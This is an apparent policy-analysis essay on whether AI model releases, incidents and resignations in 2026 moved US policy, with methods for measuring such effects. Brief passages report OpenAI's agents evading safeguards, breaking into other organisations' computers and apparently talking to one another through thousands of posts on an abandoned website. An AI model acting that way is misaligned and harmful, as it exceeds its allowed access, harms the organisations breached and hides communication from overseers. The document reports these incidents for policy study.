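By OpenAI's account, Astra was a larger step than most releases. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought the model might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. It was also the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, a rating the company gives to models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

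Astra's release caused no known harm, and it is hard to find a bill or inquiry that it prompted. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that on the day of the release two lawmakers introduced a largely symbolic bill to pause AI development. OpenAI had announced only that week that Astra was coming, so the timing was probably a coincidence.

Six days after Astra's release, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent OpenAI a letter with seven questions (Blumenthal, 2026). Only two are about Astra, and most of the others concern the July breach and new evidence that it was part of something bigger. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently written by OpenAI's agents to communicate with one another.

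Even the questions about Astra depended on the breach. OpenAI had acknowledged that the new model was harder to monitor, and Blumenthal asked why the company had released it weeks after its agents were caught evading safeguards. The breach let a senator explain in one sentence why a decline in "monitorability" mattered, when before July it would have interested mainly specialists.

Astra also had competition for attention. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the same week, and Coxon resigned five days after Astra's release.

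### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. On September 8 he wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within about a day the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

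Coxon's resignation revealed no new AI ability or damage, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google with a similar warning in 2023. But Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares in Anthropic, so it was harder to accuse him of promoting the company. Several people still at Anthropic, including the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him. He could also point to actual incidents, and Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* notes that he cited the recent cases of AI systems getting into other people's computers.

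The resignation fits Kingdon's older category of a symbol. It was not a focusing event under Birkland's narrower definition, because an advocate chose its timing and message.

Many members of Congress responded immediately. On September 9, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, demanded urgent action that week. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a special committee on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

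Coxon did not persuade everyone. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. People can dispute a harm that experts have to infer, such as extinction, but nobody could deny that the breach had happened, even though it was less frightening.

The table counts days from each event to the congressional action that followed it. It does not assume that the event caused the action.

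| Event | Date in 2026 | Visible harm | Bill or inquiry that followed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Announced July 16, OpenAI took responsibility July 21 | Some internal data and credentials exposed | AI Kill Switch Act, July 23 | 7 from the first announcement, 2 from the second |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | None known | Blumenthal's letter, September 9, mostly about the breach | 6 |
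| Coxon's resignation | September 8 | None | The same letter, September 9 | 1 |
| | | | Senator Kennedy's kill switch bill, planned for September 16 | 8 |

### Two readings of OpenAI's "policy window"

On September 9, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, used Kingdon's term "policy window" in a public statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. The rules would be based on what a model can do and would include common tests, independent assessments and incident reports.

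Lehane also endorsed four California bills awaiting Governor Newsom's signature. One dealt with organisations that assess AI risks, another with standards for AI auditors, and a third with young people's use of companion chatbots. The fourth would require gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards, so that an AI model's advice would be less useful to someone planning a biological attack.

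Lehane wrote that "the recent jump in capabilities" had led OpenAI to reconsider some of these bills, which it had not endorsed in the past. In March 2025, the company had asked the White House for protection from state AI laws. It now wanted states to keep legislating until Congress acted, and said that development might have to slow down or stop. A developer sees what its model can do before anyone else, so it could plausibly be the first to change its mind. If so, Astra affected policy in a way that a count of bills would miss, since opposition from large developers had helped to weaken earlier laws.

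The statement can also be read as an attempt to shape a law that OpenAI expected anyway. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that Sam Altman was already promoting the company's plan for federal oversight on Capitol Hill in June, so neither the breach nor Astra can explain that part of its position. OpenAI endorsed the California bills after the legislature had passed them, when its support could affect little except the governor's decision. Lehane did not commit OpenAI to any particular federal bill, and he wanted the rules to cover only a handful of leading laboratories and to leave most open models alone. There are good arguments for both limits, but members of Congress were investigating OpenAI, which also gave it reason to look cooperative.

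Lehane mentioned Astra, but neither Coxon nor Hugging Face. It is more flattering for a company to say that its product has become very powerful than to say that it lost control of one. Yet he also proposed that companies should have to notify any organisation whose security their models get around during testing, which almost exactly describes the July breach.

Both readings are probably partly right. Astra may have convinced OpenAI's leaders that rules were necessary, but they would still have preferred rules that suited them. A better test of the company's sincerity would be whether it supports a specific federal bill that would impose real costs on it.

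By the end of that week, Newsom had signed two AI bills. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* notes that neither contained a kill switch requirement like the one in SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier. California's legislature finishes its work at the end of August in election years, so the texts were complete before Astra came out or Coxon resigned, though the July breach could have influenced the last weeks of debate. Like the EU in 2023, California could act quickly because it already had bills in progress.

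### How the Senate talks stalled

The federal bill with the best prospects came from Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was also involved. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce it as early as the following week.

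The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill. If this refers to the same talks, it gives him too much credit, because senators can hardly have gone from no agreement to a nearly finished bill in two days. His post more likely sped up talks that were already under way.

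The momentum did not last. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, voiced concerns about the talks on September 9. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that by September 11 the senators were again disagreeing about how far the bill should go. On September 16, a week after Lehane declared the policy window open, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterms as "essentially shut".

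Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried a narrower approach. His bill would require a kill switch controlled by companies instead of the government. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no member objects. He told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably afterwards too.

At the end of September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their committee would not act before the election. Cruz said they still had no bipartisan agreement, so any markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

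Disagreements with Anthropic also put an agreement among three senators on hold when they were close to proposing a bill, according to a report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026).

### Why so much attention did not produce a law

In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was unusually strong, because members of both parties were talking about AI and had a recent incident to cite. But they disagreed about what the problem was. Lieu worried about systems that escape control, Sanders about superintelligence itself, and House Speaker Mike Johnson about rules that might "smother American innovation". The AI-related bill that Johnson did schedule for September was about data centres.

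Congress had no shortage of proposals either. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. The main ones on safety would have done very different things:

- Lieu and Moran would let the government order a shutdown, whereas Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies.
- Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted a federal programme to evaluate and monitor advanced systems. They had introduced their bill in autumn 2025, as Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) recalls.
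- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act. Their draft included independent safety audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
- Sanders and Casar wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

Several proposals were ready at once, and the sponsors of each would have to give something up to support another. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of the three main Senate proposals to move.

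The FRONTIER Act also raised the most divisive question, whether federal law should override state law. The draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Companies want a single national standard, and some members of Congress see granting one as a fair exchange for federal safety rules. Critics object that states would lose the ability to act while Congress did little.

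This dispute had already defeated stronger versions of the idea. Before the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed on a compromise to shorten the ban on state laws from ten years to five. Blackburn then withdrew her support (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*). That December, Republican divisions still kept the issue out of the annual defence bill (Everett, 2025, *AI regulation delays plague Congress*). California's new laws probably made a bargain harder, because as states regulate more, companies become keener on an override and the states' supporters would lose more by agreeing to one.

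The politics stream was the least favourable. Voters seemed to want regulation. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 86% supported a guaranteed ability to shut down AI systems. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, the Speaker largely controls what reaches the House floor, and the president can veto what passes. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that President Trump wrote on September 14 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) identifies his opposition to regulation as an obstacle. The order he had signed in June provided for voluntary testing.

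The approaching election also left members very little time to act on the opportunity a sudden event had created. On July 21, the day OpenAI took responsibility for the breach, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026). When Solender wrote about the reaction to Coxon on September 11, the House planned to meet on four more days before the election.

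The election also gave some supporters of regulation a reason to wait. Democrats hoped to win control of one or both chambers, so they had less reason to accept a weak compromise in September when they might have more power in January. Representative Joe Morelle of New York told Solender that AI should be a top priority "in the next Congress".

### After the midterms

In December, bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any bills that do not pass before the new Congress convenes in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

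Interest in AI continued in the meantime. Sanders, who had been trying to make AI a campaign issue, said it had become a major one all over the country. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. This is weak evidence of agreement on policy, because "guardrails" could mean anything from a voluntary test to a ban, and Congress disagreed over which of these to adopt.

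The proposed select committee may be the most lasting result. Lieu had privately suggested one to Democratic leaders, and most of Solender's sources thought it had a decent chance if Democrats won the House, despite complaints from members who didn't want to lose jurisdiction. A committee on AI could keep working after public interest fades, as the special committees did after Sputnik, or it could let members avoid the issue by sending it there.

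It is also too early to say that the events of 2026 failed to move Congress. Congress took more than sixteen months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and Birkland looked for effects over two years. A two-year period for the Hugging Face breach runs until July 2028.

### Can the three events be ranked?

Coxon's resignation seems to have had the widest immediate effect on what members of Congress talked about, but the breach was more useful to members who wanted something specific. When Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill in mid-September, a week after Coxon's post, they argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger. They used the resignation's publicity to make an argument based on the incidents. Astra's release had the least visible effect in Congress, although it may have changed OpenAI's position.

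The events can't be ranked more firmly because they were not independent. Coxon cited the incidents, and the incidents made Astra's weaknesses easier to understand. Blumenthal's letter came a day after the resignation, criticised the release and was mostly about the breach, so it could count as a response to any of the three. Nobody knows how members would have reacted to Coxon's post without the break-ins, or to the break-ins if he had not resigned.

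The congressional calendar also distorts the comparison. OpenAI disclosed the breach shortly before Congress's August break, whereas Coxon resigned when members were in Washington and about to face voters. The number of days between event and response therefore partly reflects when Congress was meeting. It also depends on the starting date chosen, and the kill switch bill was drafted before any possible starting date. Separating these influences would require comparing these events with similar ones, or finding evidence of what officials were planning beforehand.

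The contrast between incidents and releases is less sharp than it seems, because the Hugging Face breach was a demonstration of capability as well as a failure of control. OpenAI's models could break in only because they had become very good at hacking, and the company said the incident implied that abilities measured in tests also worked in the real world. Unlike an ordinary release, the breach took place on somebody else's computers, and the developer did not choose the date.

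## How can one tell whether a release, and not something else, moved policy?

Explanations based on focusing events can easily become circular, so that no outcome counts against the theory. Almost any new law has some earlier event that could have prompted it, and if no law passes, the researcher can conclude that the event was not focusing.

Birkland's lecture slides, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), link 16 American earthquake measures to particular earthquakes. The Field Act, which required safer school buildings in California, passed in 1933, the year an earthquake in Long Beach wrecked a school. Other links are much looser. Birkland matches a Californian law of 1986 with an earthquake in Mexico City, and a national law of 1977 with several earthquakes, including one in Alaska thirteen years earlier. He had other evidence for some of these links, such as the scientists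 who campaigned for a national programme. But anyone who accepts delays that long and earthquakes abroad could match almost any law to an earthquake.

Matching an event to a later policy is even easier for AI. A congressional memo cited by the R Street Institute counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first four months of 2025, or nearly 60 a week. Any release that spring came just before dozens of bills, whether or not it prompted any of them.

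Researchers can choose the releases before looking at their effects and include the ones that led nowhere, as with Birkland's potential focusing events. Birkland does some of this in his slides by comparing earthquakes with hurricanes. He found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much as the earthquakes had. But in his 2019 paper he concedes that scholars tend to study fields where disasters are common, and so may be choosing their cases by the result they want to explain. He also thinks it would be more interesting to find an event that had less effect than expected.

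### A procedure for AI releases

A researcher could apply this reply to AI in six steps:

1. Choose the releases by a fixed rule, such as every new flagship model from five named developers between two dates. Fame is a bad criterion, because press coverage is one of the things to measure.
2. Record the features of each release, such as who might be harmed and whether officials knew beforehand. The people who do this should not know what policy followed.
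3. Measure attention, agenda and decisions separately.
4. Estimate a baseline, meaning the level each measure would probably have reached without the release.
5. Set a window, a fixed number of weeks before and after each date.
6. Make the same measurements around similar dates when nobody released a major model.

The researcher should publish the plan before analysing the data, as Paluch did for his study of news tone. Otherwise the researcher may be tempted to adjust the window until an effect appears.

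Researchers can measure attention with newspaper articles, and the agenda with hearings, bill introductions and floor speeches. For the agenda, *CoCoHD* (2024) provides a dataset of congressional committee hearings, and *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) provides speeches from 28 European parliaments, sorted into 21 policy topics.

Deciding what to count is harder. In October 2023, the House Energy and Commerce Committee held its first AI hearing of the year. According to Mondaq, its chair pointed out that this was also the committee's seventh hearing on data privacy. A researcher searching for "artificial intelligence" would count the hearing as a new agenda item, although the committee was largely continuing its earlier work on privacy.

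The length of the window matters even more. Sam Altman first testified to Congress on May 16, 2023, in a week when committees in both chambers held AI hearings (Connecticut Public, 2023). That was 167 days after ChatGPT's launch, so a 30-day window would have missed it. But a 167-day window also includes the release of GPT-4 and the letter calling for a pause.

The problem is worse for decisions, because with Birkland's two-year windows, almost every AI law would fall within the windows of many releases. Counting within windows therefore works best for attention and can work for hearings, but for laws, one usually has to look more closely at how each came about.

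### Excess attention and its half-life

Excess attention is the attention an issue receives beyond what it would have received anyway:

*E(t) = A(t) − B(t)*

Here *A(t)* is the number of articles observed in week *t* after the release, and *B(t)* is the number expected from the baseline. The half-life is the time the excess takes to fall to half of its peak. If the excess shrinks by the same proportion every week, any two weeks after the peak are enough to calculate it:

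*h = d × ln 2 ÷ ln(E₁ ÷ E₂)*

*E₁* is the excess in the earlier week, *E₂* is the excess in the later week, *d* is the number of weeks between them, and ln is the natural logarithm. The same formulas work for hearings.

The numbers in this example are invented. In the eight weeks before a release, newspapers published an average of 100 articles a week about AI, and Congress held an average of one AI hearing a week. Neither number was rising or falling, so these averages serve as the baseline.

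| Week after release (invented data) | Articles observed | Excess articles | Hearings observed | Excess hearings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 400 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 380 | 280 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 240 | 140 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 200 | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 170 | 70 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 150 | 50 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 135 | 35 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2,075 | 1,275 | 16 | 8 |

The number of excess articles peaks at 400 in the first week and falls to 200 in the third, so its half-life is two weeks. Hearings peak in the sixth week, when the number of excess articles has fallen below a fifth of its peak. A researcher who stopped counting after three weeks would conclude that the release had attracted attention without affecting the agenda.

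The half-life of the hearings is much less reliable. The excess number of hearings falls from 3 in the sixth week to 1 in the eighth, which gives a half-life of about 1.3 weeks. If the committee had postponed one hearing in the eighth week, the excess would have been zero and the formula would not have worked. Actual hearing counts are also small. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) lists four AI-focused hearings in Congress in one week of September 2025.

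The increase is also weaker evidence than it looks because the numbers are small. Congress held 8 hearings in the eight weeks before the invented release and 16 in the eight weeks after it. If 24 hearings fell at random over the sixteen weeks, at least 16 would land in the second half about 8% of the time. Real hearings often come in groups, because committees plan several on the same subject, so chance could produce such a difference even more often.

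The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose that coverage had averaged the same 100 articles a week before the release but was growing by five articles every week. If that growth had continued without the release, newspapers would have published 1,120 articles in the next eight weeks, not 800. The total excess would then be 955 articles instead of 1,275, even though the observed coverage is the same.

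Comparing the same dates in another year helps account for the legislative calendar. Suppose that in the same sixteen weeks of the previous year, when there was no major release, hearings rose from 6 in the first half to 10 in the second because Congress had returned from a recess. Subtracting that increase of 4 from this year's increase of 8 leaves 4 hearings that the calendar does not explain. Researchers call this calculation a difference-in-differences.

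### Trends, anticipation and other causes

The half-life formula assumes that attention eventually returns to its old level. After ChatGPT's release, interest in AI seems to have stayed higher, so researchers need a method that can separate a lasting change from a short burst. An interrupted time series does this by fitting a line to many observations before the event and checking whether the line changes afterwards:

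*Y(t) = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T) + error*

*Y(t)* is the number of hearings or articles in week *t*, and *T* is the week of the release. *D* is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. *b* is the existing trend, *c* is the immediate jump, and *d* is now the change in the trend. Paluch looked for this kind of change in trend in the main tests of news tone.

This method protects against crediting an event with a change that was already happening. Birkland cites the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that civilian nuclear power was "for all practical purposes, dead" by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident that many people believe destroyed the American industry. A simple comparison of the years before and after the accident would miss this earlier decline, so a model needs to include it.

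People may also react to an event before it happens. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studied how a US presidential election affected people's conversations with AI. Because everybody knew the date of the election, the study measured changes from the moment the Associated Press called the result. It also compared Americans with users elsewhere. Political conversation increased in both groups, but mainly Americans took more positions or used more emotional language. The comparison separated the attention any big news story gets from the reaction of the people it affected.

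AI companies often announce or preview a model before its launch, so a researcher could start measuring from the first public report or leave the last few weeks before the launch out of the baseline. A study of officials' responses may need an earlier starting date, since officials sometimes see a model before the public does, as with GPT-5.6.

Releases that come close together are harder to analyze. One option is to treat all releases within, say, four weeks of each other as a single episode, which avoids counting the same hearing twice but leaves fewer cases. An interrupted time series also cannot separate the effect of a release from that of a lobbying campaign or a resignation in the same week, as in September 2026.

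Experiments can isolate the effect of lobbying. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports one in which researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. They randomly assigned offices to receive a story, expert information or background on the think tank, then compared responses. Researchers can't assign AI releases at random, but repeating such an experiment shortly before and after a major release might show whether the release made legislators more receptive.

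Economic conditions and party control matter too. Research on state AI policy from 2018 to 2022, described in an interview published by the Niskanen Center, found that states were less likely to adopt such policy when inflation or unemployment rose, and more likely to when Democrats controlled the whole state government. An election or a recession around the time of a release could therefore hide the release's effect on policy or be mistaken for it.

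Several of these problems can combine, as they do in counts of state AI bills. By late March 2023, lawmakers in at least 28 states had introduced AI bills or resolutions that year, compared with at least 17 states in all of 2022, according to LexisNexis (2023). ChatGPT may well have increased the number of bills, but we can't tell from this comparison by how much, because the two numbers come from different trackers and the 2022 number covers only "general" AI bills. Some state legislatures, including that of Texas, also hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so fewer legislatures were in regular session in 2022.

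### Tracing a single decision

Researchers can use process tracing to investigate one decision in detail. They work out what each explanation implies about drafts, meetings and dates, then check whether the evidence matches. Political scientists distinguish a "hoop test", which an explanation must pass to remain plausible, from a "smoking gun", which strongly supports an explanation if found but does not refute it if missing.

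The date of a draft provides a hoop test, since an event must come before the draft to be the reason for it. The Hugging Face breach fails this test for the AI Kill Switch Act. A bill introduced in Massachusetts in early 2023 comes close to a smoking gun because, according to its title, the sponsor drafted it with ChatGPT's help to regulate models like ChatGPT. The release clearly influenced that bill, but the title doesn't show whether the sponsor would have introduced a different AI bill without it.

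Comparing versions of a law can show when its contents changed. The European Commission's 108-page proposal for the AI Act mentioned "chatbot" only once. The Japan Times (2023) reported that generative AI was still not prominent in EU lawmakers' plans in February 2023, but that by mid-April members of the European Parliament were hurrying to update the rules. This suggests that the Parliament came to see the issue as urgent two to four months after ChatGPT's launch, when GPT-4 and the pause letter could also have contributed. The timing doesn't show where the idea of regulating general-purpose systems began, since the member states had already agreed on rules for them in December 2022.

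A release can also help an older bill pass without changing its text. In June 2023, some people in Washington argued that existing bills on data protection and algorithm audits could deal with most of the problems of generative AI, according to Gulf News. If one of those bills had passed that summer, ChatGPT might have affected when it passed, even though the text was written without it in mind. Researchers therefore have to study a release's effect on a law's contents separately from its effect on the law's chances of passing.

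Sometimes the people who wrote a bill say that something other than a model release prompted it. In April 2026, Senate committee staff said that a bill to protect children who use chatbots drew on recent hearings and the views of parents' advocates (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). This is useful evidence against attributing the bill to a model released that month, but it is the staff's own account, and politicians are not always good judges of what influences them.

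### Studies of outbreaks and shootings

Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, compared what American state legislators said about the influence of mass shootings with how they voted. Their fixed definition of a mass shooting required at least four victims to die in one public incident unrelated to other crime. They estimated the positions of 14,585 legislators from votes on gun bills from 2011 to 2022, then used a difference-in-differences analysis to test whether legislators with a shooting in their district changed position compared with others.

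On average, the legislators did not measurably change. The analysis covered 53 shootings and 90 affected legislators, and its margin of error rules out an average shift larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation across legislators. Yet in interviews, Californian legislators with a shooting in their district said they were more responsive than this result suggests, though they also described strong pressure to stay with their party. Process tracing that relied only on such interviews could easily exaggerate the effect of an event.

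Chen and Kappelman also show why it matters to include events that led nowhere. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, two Republicans who represented the area supported a strict new gun law in Connecticut. The shooting may have overcome party loyalty there, but the other cases show that this is not typical, and anyone who started with the Connecticut law would miss them. Relying only on the average can lead to the opposite mistake, because an average close to zero can hide one event that mattered a great deal.

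Votes are only one measure of whether an event moved policy. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, whose earlier research Chen and Kappelman cite, found that states introduced about 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting. Republican-controlled legislatures also passed more laws loosening gun restrictions. So shootings can put guns on the agenda and even lead to new laws without changing how the legislators closest to the shootings vote.

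The study of disease outbreaks by DeLeo and colleagues covers more of the agenda and isn't limited to outbreaks that moved Congress. Swine flu made hundreds of thousands of people ill, but the researchers found no clear effect on news coverage or the *Congressional Record*. The 2014 Ebola epidemic increased coverage in the *New York Times* but had no clear effect on the *Congressional Record*. Ebola may still have affected policy, since DeLeo's earlier research found fairly strong policy change after the epidemic.

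Some of the study's percentages also need correction. DeLeo and colleagues report that an increase of about 1.7 million COVID-19 cases in a quarter was associated with almost 70% more entries in the *Congressional Record*. They seem to have read the model's coefficient, 0.706, directly as a percentage. Models of this type normally use a logarithmic scale, on which that coefficient means the number of entries roughly doubled. The correction for bird flu is much smaller, from 32% to 37%.

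Quarterly data would be too coarse for AI, because several important models may come out in the same quarter. The outbreak model also had no separate term for a long-term trend or for elections. A study of AI releases would need both, since political interest in AI was growing before most of the releases it would examine.

### What exists for AI

No published study seems to have chosen a set of AI releases in advance and compared congressional hearings or bills around those releases with those around dates without a release. The closest research examines what politicians say about AI, and most of it is organised around a single release, ChatGPT.

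*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. The long baseline is a strength, and an increase in four such different places makes a purely national cause, such as an American election, unlikely. But the study cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4 or the warnings of 2023, which were also international news.

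Politicians can talk more about AI without changing what they say about it. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer examined the European Parliament's documents on AI from 2020 to 2024 and found that its narratives changed little, even after ChatGPT. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from the German internet research centre CAIS, reports that the Parliament remained confident that governments could manage AI and kept calling for coordinated regulation. This finding and that of Suter and colleagues can both be true, because Suter and colleagues measured how much politicians talked about AI and how they framed it, while Goldmann and Plümer studied narratives.

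Public debate can also grow without much involvement from politicians. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) analysed opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers before and after ChatGPT's release. Its preliminary results suggest that academics led the debate while politicians were relatively silent. A researcher who used newspaper debate to measure Sweden's political agenda would therefore have overestimated how much attention politicians paid to AI.

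Even a large dataset cannot show how much a release changed debate if it starts after the release. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers more than 1.5 million speeches and other contributions from 33 parliaments to study the politics of AI and work. The data begin in 2023, so they can show how debate developed after ChatGPT but not how much it differed from before. They run until April 2026, so they could still be useful for studying later releases, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Mythos.

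*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, to find out how far the industry's view of the technology shaped them. This is a good way to study frames, but to find out whether a release caused the hearings, a researcher would also need to look at the weeks when the subcommittee held none.

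## What conditions would let a capability release open a policy window?

A capability release is most likely to change policy when people in and around government are already prepared to use it. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer have turned Kingdon's framework into a hypothesis that could prove false. As Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer put it in *Methods and Best Practices in Multiple Streams Applications*, agenda change becomes more likely if a policy window opens, the streams are ready for coupling and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. That covers every kind of policy, from housing to water. For AI, one can be more specific. A release is more likely to lead to new policy if:

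1. It points to a specific harm, and the people at risk can tell that they are at risk.
2. Officials see the new ability themselves or hear of it from someone they trust.
3. Somebody has already drafted a suitable proposal.
4. An institution with the necessary authority can act quickly.
5. An organised group keeps pressing the issue after the news coverage fades.
6. The political calendar leaves enough time.
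7. No stronger frame, such as a race with a rival country, takes over.

Any of these claims would be false if, over many releases, meeting the condition made no difference to whether a policy window opened. Claims that a condition is necessary are easier to refute, because one clear exception is enough. The claim about frames applies only to policies that restrict or oversee AI, because framing AI as a race can help policies that promote it. All seven claims are based on cases whose outcomes are already known, so only future releases can test them properly.

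### A specific harm and a trusted messenger

Officials have little reason to put other work aside for a vague danger. Brookings describes a checklist by the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis for predicting which issues reach the agenda. Its items include how severe a problem seems and how directly it affects the people who decide. According to *Travelling Far and Wide?* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022), a government is very likely to act on a problem that seems to threaten its re-election. But people who don't know they are at risk are unlikely to vote on that risk.

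Some evidence from AI suggests that the type of concern matters. According to Brookings, a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media tended to come before attention in Congress, but only when people discussed AI's economic effects rather than its ethical implications. Economic concerns aren't always specific, so the study is only indirect evidence that specificity matters.

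Claude Mythos is the strongest supporting case because the warning was about hacking, and the Treasury could summon the banks exposed to it. Britain's 2023 summit is the strongest counterexample because the risk at issue there was extinction, which threatens everyone rather than a specific group.

Officials also depend on other people to tell them what a new system means. Policy scholars use the term "problem broker" for someone who persuades officials that a condition is a problem, whether or not that person has a solution. In *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026) expect recognised experts to be especially influential when data are scarce, because their reputation partly makes up for the missing evidence. Data are usually scarce in the first days after a release, when few outsiders have tested the system.

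A private demonstration makes officials less dependent on experts, but whoever gives it can also choose how to frame it. Officials who see an impressive ability may simply want more of it. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* reports that Sam Altman met federal policymakers to describe what the company's new models can do, including agents that work together on hard problems. In the newsletter, OpenAI used the meeting to argue for a national framework that would keep America ahead.

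The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 supports the claim about messengers, because the order followed a report from Amazon, which has close ties to Anthropic and no obvious wish to harm it. The release of GPT-6 Astra counts against the claim, because Congress did very little about it even though OpenAI itself rated the model's hacking ability "critical". However, members who were investigating OpenAI may not have trusted the company.

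### A proposal and somebody to promote it

Kingdon, quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, wrote that policy entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". A prepared proposal must also meet several "criteria for survival" listed by Herweg and colleagues. Specialists have to think it is technically feasible, affordable and compatible with their values, and it needs a reasonable chance of winning a majority. Meeting these criteria can take years of argument, while a burst of attention may last weeks.

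The American policy on dangerous pathogens is the strongest evidence for having a proposal ready. The government adopted it within months of the ferret experiments, after leaving a similar proposal unanswered for more than four years. The Fable 5 order is the strongest counterexample, since nobody seems to have prepared a measure like it in advance.

Hemesath and Wenzelburger think such exceptions reveal a gap in Kingdon's framework. When a problem is very new, specialists may know too little to have worked out a solution, yet governments sometimes act anyway, using "ad-hoc solutions" such as the precautionary principle, restricting something until there is evidence that it is safe. Hemesath and Wenzelburger cite the European moratorium on genetically modified organisms as one example.

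Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect these stopgap measures to be broader than worked-out policies and more vulnerable to new findings. The Fable 5 order fits both descriptions, as it covered every foreign national and lasted 18 days. But the European moratorium lasted about six years, so a stopgap need not be brief. Hemesath and Wenzelburger illustrate their theory with examples and have not tested it systematically, but they give good reason to weaken the claim. Governments can restrict a new technology without a ready proposal, but they will find it harder to write a detailed rule for it.

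Too many proposals can also be a problem, which some scholars call "window overload". In September 2026, supporters of AI safety bills in Congress had several to choose from and could not agree on one.

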